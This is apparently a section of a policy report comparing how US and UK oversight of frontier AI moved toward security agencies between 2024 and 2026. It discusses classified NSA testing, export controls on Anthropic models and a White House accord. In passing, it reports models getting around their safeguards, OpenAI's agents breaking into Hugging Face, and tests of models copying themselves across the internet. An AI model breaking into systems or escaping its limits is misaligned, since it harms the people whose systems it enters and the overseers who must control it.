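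The White House's AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to seek "a strong return on investment for the American taxpayer" from its chip subsidies and to remove "extraneous policy requirements". Thirty days later, the department agreed to take shares in Intel and dropped the extra workforce rules attached to the company's grants. The plan had not mentioned shares, but the deal achieved both aims. This is better evidence of the motive for the deal than Trump's complaint about the Intel chief executive's Chinese investments.

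The Genesis Mission also fits industrial policy, or science policy, since the government is paying for research and working with the companies that supply the computers. The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 do not fit industrial policy well, because the sums were too small to support an industry and the military was buying something it wanted to use. Routine purchasing explains them better than any of the three theories.

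### The events against the five tests

In the table, an event rated "strong" clearly meets the test, one rated "weak" meets it only in part, and one rated "absent" shows little or no sign of meeting it. The ratings in the first six rows are based on each event as it stood at the time. The last three rows cover the 2026 decisions that look most like securitization.

| Event | Language | Authority | Legal instrument | Secrecy | Ordinary rules set aside |
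|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Absent |
| UK institute renamed (February 2025) | Strong | Absent | Absent | Weak | Absent |
| US AISI becomes CAISI (June 2025) | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Pentagon contracts (July 2025) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent |
| Intel stake (August 2025) | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong |
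| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Weak | Absent | Absent | Weak | Absent |
| Anthropic designated a supply chain risk (March 2026) | Strong | Strong | Strong | Absent | Strong |
| Order on frontier models (2 June 2026) | Weak | Strong | Absent | Strong | Weak |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models (June 2026) | Weak | Absent | Strong | Absent | Weak |

Only three of the thirty marks for 2024 and 2025 are strong, each for a different event, compared with seven of the fifteen for 2026. This exaggerates the change, because the rows for 2026 leave out milder events such as CAISI's new testing agreements. Still, no event in 2024 or 2025 has a strong mark for authority, the mark that matters most to a claim that civilian oversight has been lost.

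Several marks are debatable. NSM-25 gets a strong mark for secrecy because Biden ordered classified tests and a classified annex, but someone who gives more weight to US AISI's published reports could mark it weak. Peter Kyle's language is strong because he described a danger to the British way of life when he renamed the UK institute, though he asked for no new powers.

The Pentagon's contracts get only a weak mark for authority. A military body made the decision, but it was choosing its own suppliers and took no authority from a civilian regulator. The contracts also get a weak mark for the legal instrument, because defence purchasing law allows their flexible form, but Congress created that form for ordinary prototypes.

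The Intel stake is the hardest case to classify. Officials withheld grants to obtain shares that Congress had not told them to take. Setting aside ordinary rules in this way is a strong sign of securitization, but governments also bend rules for commercial reasons. Because a civilian department acted under a subsidy law and the terms were public, the pressure on Intel fits forceful industrial policy better than securitization.

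The order of 2 June 2026 gets a strong mark for authority because its text gives the NSA director the final determination on the threshold for covered models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes setting that threshold as a joint task of the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would justify a weak mark because two of the three are civilian. Officials also wrote the framework without asking for public comments, although NIST often asks for them even on voluntary guidance.

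The export controls show that officials can use strong security powers without involving a security agency. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), drawing on Axios and Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, applying the controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. The Commerce Department feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users might get the models, and relied on its legal authority over emerging technologies. Anthropic then switched the models off worldwide. Deregulation cannot explain this, and industrial policy explains it poorly, because the government stopped the export of an American product that it should have promoted under the Action Plan.

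### How deregulation can leave security agencies in charge

The explanations can also work together. Suppose ten offices check AI models, two of them in security agencies. If the government closes six of the civilian offices, the security agencies' share of oversight rises from a fifth to a half, even though they have gained no staff or powers.

Something similar happened in the United States in 2025. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for NSM-25, so Trump's review under Executive Order 14179 could have led him to withdraw it, but he kept it for another 16 months. Classified testing by the NSA and the Department of Energy therefore remained official policy after the plan for mandatory company reports had ended.

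In June 2026 Trump went further with an executive order that gave the NSA a new decision to make. But he opened the order, published by the White House, by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that he kept to voluntary cooperation with industry. Fudan University links the order's 30-day limit on early access to the views of officials such as David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who did not want safety reviews to become, in practice, a requirement for approval before release.

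People who wanted less regulation helped to shape a security scheme. It suits the companies, which accept no legal duty, and the NSA, which gets a chance to see their models. The public gets no rule that a court could enforce and no access to the test results.

CAISI still tests models by agreement, so security agencies are not the only federal overseers left. CAISI had tested unreleased models before the June order, though Ropes & Gray called that order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. But federal testing plans no longer include some of the risks that US AISI had planned to work on, such as algorithmic discrimination.

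Fudan University divides Trump's policy into three steps, in which he first dismantled Biden's rules, then steered resources through the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, and finally intervened directly in the dispute with Anthropic. This account describes the mix of deregulation, industrial policy and direct intervention better than any single motive does. But the steps overlapped more than the account suggests. The White House had already planned security evaluations and high-security data centres in July 2025, and had also asked the Pentagon to negotiate priority access to private computing for use in a national emergency.

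### Britain and the United States compared

The US and UK governments looked most alike in February 2025. Neither signed the Paris summit's joint statement, although more than 60 nations did, according to the Associated Press (2025). Kyle renamed the UK institute three days after Vance's speech. But Kyle kept most of the institute's safety work under another name, whereas Vance dismissed safety as a subject.

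Deregulation cannot explain why the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, because the UK had no binding duties on frontier developers that it could remove. It may help explain why ministers delayed their promised AI bill. Industrial policy played a clearer part in the renaming, since ministers presented it as a way to "unleash growth" and announced their agreement with Anthropic at the same time.

After that, the two countries' policies diverged. The UK kept its research institute inside a civilian ministry until Andy Burnham broke up the ministry in 2026, then moved it to another civilian office. The institute stopped studying bias but continued to study loss of control and publish results. In the United States, Lutnick narrowed the US institute's remit, the White House removed a new director after four days, and Trump replaced the policy documents that the institute's work was based on.

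Rachovitsa sees the same shift in both countries and reports that NIST told scientists working with the US institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. She also objects to the American focus on "demonstrable risks", because a danger remains speculative if nobody studies it. Her objection is sound, but it applies mainly to the United States. British researchers were still measuring whether models could copy themselves across the internet, a risk that researchers have to study before they can demonstrate it.

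The British case therefore has more security language than the American one in 2025, but less institutional change. Its greatest weakness is that a US security decision could interrupt civilian oversight in the UK. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to temporarily withhold new models from the UK testers.

### Did the change of president cause it?

If Trump's election explains the timing, the main changes should date from January 2025, and policies begun under Biden should have ended. The civilian rules fit this pattern. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting requirement, and he revised the rules for federal agencies within months.

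The security and industrial policies had begun earlier, and many continued:

- US AISI signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them.
- Biden gave the NSA its classified cyber tests in October 2024, and Trump widened its role in 2026.
- Biden's chip subsidies paid for what became the Intel stake.
- In NSM-25, Biden sought faster military purchasing of AI. Trump gave agencies 120 days in NSPM-11 to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff.
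- Both presidents wanted more computing for security agencies. In NSPM-11, the White House also called for an "AI test range" for national security uses.

Even in industrial policy, Trump did not break with Biden immediately. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure six days before leaving office, and Trump kept it in force until 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, according to Counsel Stack.

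Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who saw continuity between the two national security memorandums, makes a similar point about holding commanders responsible for their use of AI. But according to Fudan University, Biden relied more on international norms and on testing by civilian bodies such as NIST, while Trump put the safeguards into security contracts and the military and intelligence agencies' own systems. The change of president thus affected who checked the AI more than whether security agencies would use it.

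Neither deregulation nor industrial policy explains the timing of the largest change. Trump had been in office for more than 16 months when he gave the NSA director the decision about covered models. Klare attributes the new approach to AI models that got around their safeguards, the dispute with Anthropic, and the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. Experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so restricting one model would not have solved the problem.

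In the UK, a change of government did not cause the institute's renaming, though American influence may still have mattered. The Labour government had been in power for seven months when it renamed the institute, and until then had kept it running under its old name.

No one can know what a Democratic president would have done about Mythos in April 2026, but they would have inherited NSM-25, which already made the NSA responsible for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and would have had the same reason to ask the agency for help.

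## What is gained and lost when security bodies take over AI oversight?

President Trump gave the NSA a say over frontier models after promising to leave AI companies alone. Several writers treat events like this as a warning. They argue that governments will eventually intervene in powerful AI, that security agencies are less accountable than civilian regulators, and that modest civilian rules now would reduce the risk of concentrated state control later.

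American events since 2024 support the prediction that governments will intervene, and they show a clear loss of openness when a security agency runs the tests. There is much less evidence that early civilian rules would prevent this. Security agencies know things about hacking that civilian testers do not, and they can act quickly.

### Who makes the argument

Dean Ball, an American policy writer on the political right, opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he makes an exception for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI. He reasons that if a criminal used one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage, the victims could never recover that sum from a company worth $800 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives Anthropic too little reason to prevent such an attack. Ball also fears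 that national security officials will try to keep frontier AI for themselves once they understand what it can do. He therefore wants sceptics of state power to help define the state's role early, and private institutions to stand between the government and the developers.

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects officials to add restrictions after each scare. Hosting companies would need permission to offer a model, developers to release one, and multinationals to export a model's weights. He wants Congress to pass a minimal law soon, because laws that follow a shock often give more power to the president. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Radical Optionality* also recommends modest early steps, such as reporting requirements, secure channels for disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.

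These writers disagree about who should oversee AI. Ball relies on private bodies, while Leicht would divide the work among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls on Congress to act, noting that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

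### Would governments have intervened anyway?

The US administration took office promising deregulation, but by the summer of 2026 it had stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* attributes the change to national security officials, who had realised how dangerous the latest models could be.

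A commentary in the Washington Examiner calls the new approach a "textbook overcorrection" and argues that the administration was right the first time. But even someone who agrees can expect officials to intervene. Industry lobbying won better terms and a short delay for the June order, but Trump still signed it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop an earlier version that already disclaimed any mandatory authority. According to the Brennan Center, Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, dropped his opposition once officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Trump then signed the order 12 days after the cancelled ceremony.

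Britain is a weaker example, because ministers have not blocked any model and their institute still needs the companies' consent. California, New York and Illinois have intervened through legislation without putting security agencies in charge. Even if governments will always step in eventually, they can choose which officials do it.

### One hacking score under three arrangements

In 2024, US AISI found that OpenAI's o1 could solve 45% of a set of hacking problems. Suppose testers got the same score for a new model under each of three arrangements: the joint civilian tests of 2024, a CAISI evaluation like the one of DeepSeek in 2025, and the NSA's classified benchmark of 2026.

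| | Joint test, 2024 | CAISI evaluation, 2025 | NSA benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score? | The developer, then the public | The public | Cleared officials, and others "as appropriate" |
| Who can challenge it? | Anyone who repeats the public tests | Anyone who repeats the public tests | The developer, informally, if officials share the score |
| What can a court review? | Very little, since the score has no legal effect | Very little, for the same reason | Perhaps a later decision under another law |
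| What can Congress do? | Question officials in public | Question officials in public | Question officials mostly in private |

Under the two civilian arrangements, outsiders could check some of the results. A researcher could run the 40 public hacking problems on o1 and dispute the result. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so outsiders could repeat many of CAISI's tests, though not those that used private questions. DeepSeek had no right of appeal, but it could respond in public, and other experts could judge who was right.

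Under the 2026 arrangement, the NSA director decides whether the score makes the model a "covered frontier model". The order, as published by the White House, offers no appeal and creates no right enforceable in court. A developer could still refuse to take part, or sue if officials later used another law against it, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that even the people who built a model may not learn its score if they lack a security clearance. Many of the specialists who protect banks and power companies would not learn it either.

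Congress can still question the NSA through its intelligence committees, but members cannot repeat classified answers to voters. Hickok notes that Trump did not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Journalists cannot get classified scores through freedom of information requests either. The conservative outlet The Blaze also objects that the order moves oversight away from NIST, which works openly, and towards the security agencies.

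The loss of openness is real, but civilian testing did not offer much legal protection either, and it was easy to be open about its scores because they were not binding. The harshest federal action against a model in 2026 also came from a civilian department, when Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic. The Brennan Center reports that Commerce apparently acted after another company warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. The resulting shutdown lasted 19 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*), and customers had no published criteria for when it might end. Giving civilian officials more power would not by itself have prevented the shutdown.

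De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release. She wants it to publish the abilities that trigger a review, set a deadline after which the company can release the model, give its reasons in writing, and let the company appeal to another authority. Export controls provide a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, so companies know when the rules apply, while keeping its methods of assessment secret.

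Her proposal would also make favouritism easier to detect. By early August about 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, but officials had not published how they chose those organisations. A bank with early access can fix flaws in its software before rivals without access know about them.

### Do early civilian rules help?

The United States has already tried two kinds of early civilian AI rules. Biden's reporting requirement had no lasting effect because it relied on an executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. California's SB 53 proved more durable, and it had been in force for five months when Trump gave the NSA its new role. It was never likely to prevent that, because state law cannot limit what federal security agencies do.

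Neither example tests the federal statute that Leicht proposes. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that voluntary review is the "legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress, because existing security laws give no obvious basis for making companies hand over models. But officials don't need that power if they can use export controls to take a model off the market. Congress could restrict that use of export controls, or at least require officials to explain it and hear an appeal.

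Congress could also strengthen the security agencies, for instance by letting the government refuse to buy or export any model the NSA had not reviewed, a possibility Hogue-Spears raised. The review would still be voluntary on paper, but few large developers could realistically skip it. Passing a law early is therefore an improvement only if it limits officials as well as companies.

Leicht calls the FRONTIER Act the best idea in the current Congress, partly because it would give independent evaluators a role. But as introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on frontier developers for three years. Supporters would face a hard trade, giving up some civilian rules that states can already pass in exchange for federal ones that a later Congress might weaken.

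### The case for security agencies

In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen defended a role for the security agencies. At that time the leading AI companies kept national security officials informed about their progress. The companies knew that alarmed officials might persuade the president or Congress to impose stricter rules, so they had a reason to keep their products fairly safe. Cowen thought these officials understood AI better than Congress did, and that the arrangement was fast and put little burden on the companies. He did not consider it undemocratic, because everyone involved stayed within existing law.

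Cowen also warned that laws become outdated quickly. He argued that a law passed in 2024 would have missed autonomous AI agents, which few outsiders worried about then. This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to requiring companies to publish risk assessments, because those would cover whatever a company had built. Cowen's claim that the informal system had avoided major catastrophes looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months after he made it. He himself predicted that this system could not last, because somebody would eventually demand a formal answer about what companies may do.

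The NSA has knowledge that a standards agency lacks. It studies how foreign hackers work and can test a model against undisclosed weaknesses. Even Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Speed also matters, because once a model can find flaws in banking software, banks may have only days to fix them.

However, the security agencies may not have enough people to oversee AI. According to the Brennan Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, and the NSA went through a political purge of its leaders in 2025. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, told SecureWorld that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models as fast as AI was advancing.

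Leicht thinks independent evaluators have more expertise than anyone else outside the developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, two nonprofit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's agents and published their findings. If such groups become better at testing than the NSA, officials will find it harder to argue that only an intelligence agency can do the work.

The NSA's advantages also apply mainly to hacking. They are a good reason to involve it in cyber tests, as both US AISI and Biden did, but they give it no special ability to judge biological risks, discrimination or loss of control.

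### Did a security mandate keep the institutes alive?

Some people defend the renamed institutes by arguing that a body devoted to "safety" would not have survived a government that disliked the word, and that a security mandate let its staff continue their work. Leicht writes that CAISI returned from "what seemed like a deathbed", though he attributes this more to its competence than to its mandate.

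The argument is plausible for the United States, where the administration dismissed safety as a subject but kept the centre and gave it a place in the AI Action Plan. It is less convincing for Britain, where the Labour government had shown no sign of wanting to close its institute.

The security mandate may have saved CAISI from closure, but it did not protect the centre's independence. After CAISI gained access to more models, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Hickok calls this censorship of a civilian body whose work is meant for the public. Britain gained more from its institute's survival, because the institute kept publishing.

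### Did warnings about humanity invite the security state?

Critics also blame the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. If those people persuade governments that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, they should expect governments to treat it like one. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* points out that states strictly regulated civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons, which left the world with the weapons and too little nuclear power. On this account, state control of AI would likewise slow civilian progress and leave military projects unrestricted.

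Some proposals for protecting humanity require strong state powers. One, called Plan A, would have the United States and China track AI chips so that each could check that the other was keeping to an agreement. Critics called this a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge, and tracking industrial chips is much narrower than watching citizens. But somebody would have to track the chips and look for hidden ones abroad, and intelligence agencies are the obvious candidates.

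Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to take the dangers of AI seriously and manage them through conventional policy. They argue that managing risks leads to more lasting cooperation between countries than naming enemies does.

However, the objection is a weak explanation for what happened in 2026. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so fear for humanity is unlikely to have moved him. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. Anthropic did draw the government in, but by warning it about the hacking abilities of one model, Mythos, and a company with no interest in humanity's survival might have had to give the same warning.

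The case for acting early carries its own risk, because people who keep predicting that security agencies will take over may make it easier for those agencies to do so. Another essay, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, is named after this risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to have the companies' work reviewed internally and externally. Each company is to hire its outside auditor by the end of December.

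The companies have in effect promised to police themselves. *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". No law backs it, and no intelligence agency has been given the job of checking the companies, so it is poor evidence of a security takeover. It looks more like the industry-friendly approach that Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking to Lawfare, expected this administration to prefer over a larger federal bureaucracy.

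The accord also resembles Ball's plan for private institutions between the state and the developers, but without a clear guarantee of their independence. The companies hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois audit law tries to prevent this by forbidding fees that depend on the findings, and it requires companies to publish redacted reports. The accord creates no law against keeping a damaging report private. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to sue it for deceiving consumers, depending on what exactly the company had said.

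### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, head of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton had told CNBC in September that AI was a "national security issue", and he opposed a pause in development because other countries would continue. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. Putting an intelligence chief who sees AI as a race in charge of the force is close to what Ball and Leicht feared.

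But the force has much less power than its name suggests. It is a small group of officials who coordinate policy, while the Space Force, which Trump said was his model, is a branch of the armed forces. Its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present the force as a conventional regulator. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role.

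Clayton is also an unusual intelligence chief. He spent more than two decades at a law firm, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He had been in his intelligence post for only two months when Trump chose him. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the force is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. If that means consumer or securities law, the companies will be able to defend themselves in open court, which they cannot do against a classified score.

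The appointment therefore confirms that security officials gain influence over AI as the government becomes more involved. The state does not yet have concentrated control, because the force has no known power of its own to inspect a company or block a release. Companies still choose whether to give the NSA their models and whether to keep the promises they made in the accord. The public does not see the NSA's scores or the rules for early access, and is not guaranteed to see the auditors' findings.

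On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' safeguards and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. If the task force asks, prosecutors must also notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. They can skip this step in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review expects the process to give companies' lawyers somewhere besides the local prosecutor's office to make their case.

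Prosecutions follow ordinary law, and a judge can throw out a weak case. But the new task force also took over the staff and open cases of the group the department formed in January to challenge state AI laws. So the officials who work most closely with Clayton's force on enforcement are also responsible for the federal campaign against the country's strictest civilian rules.
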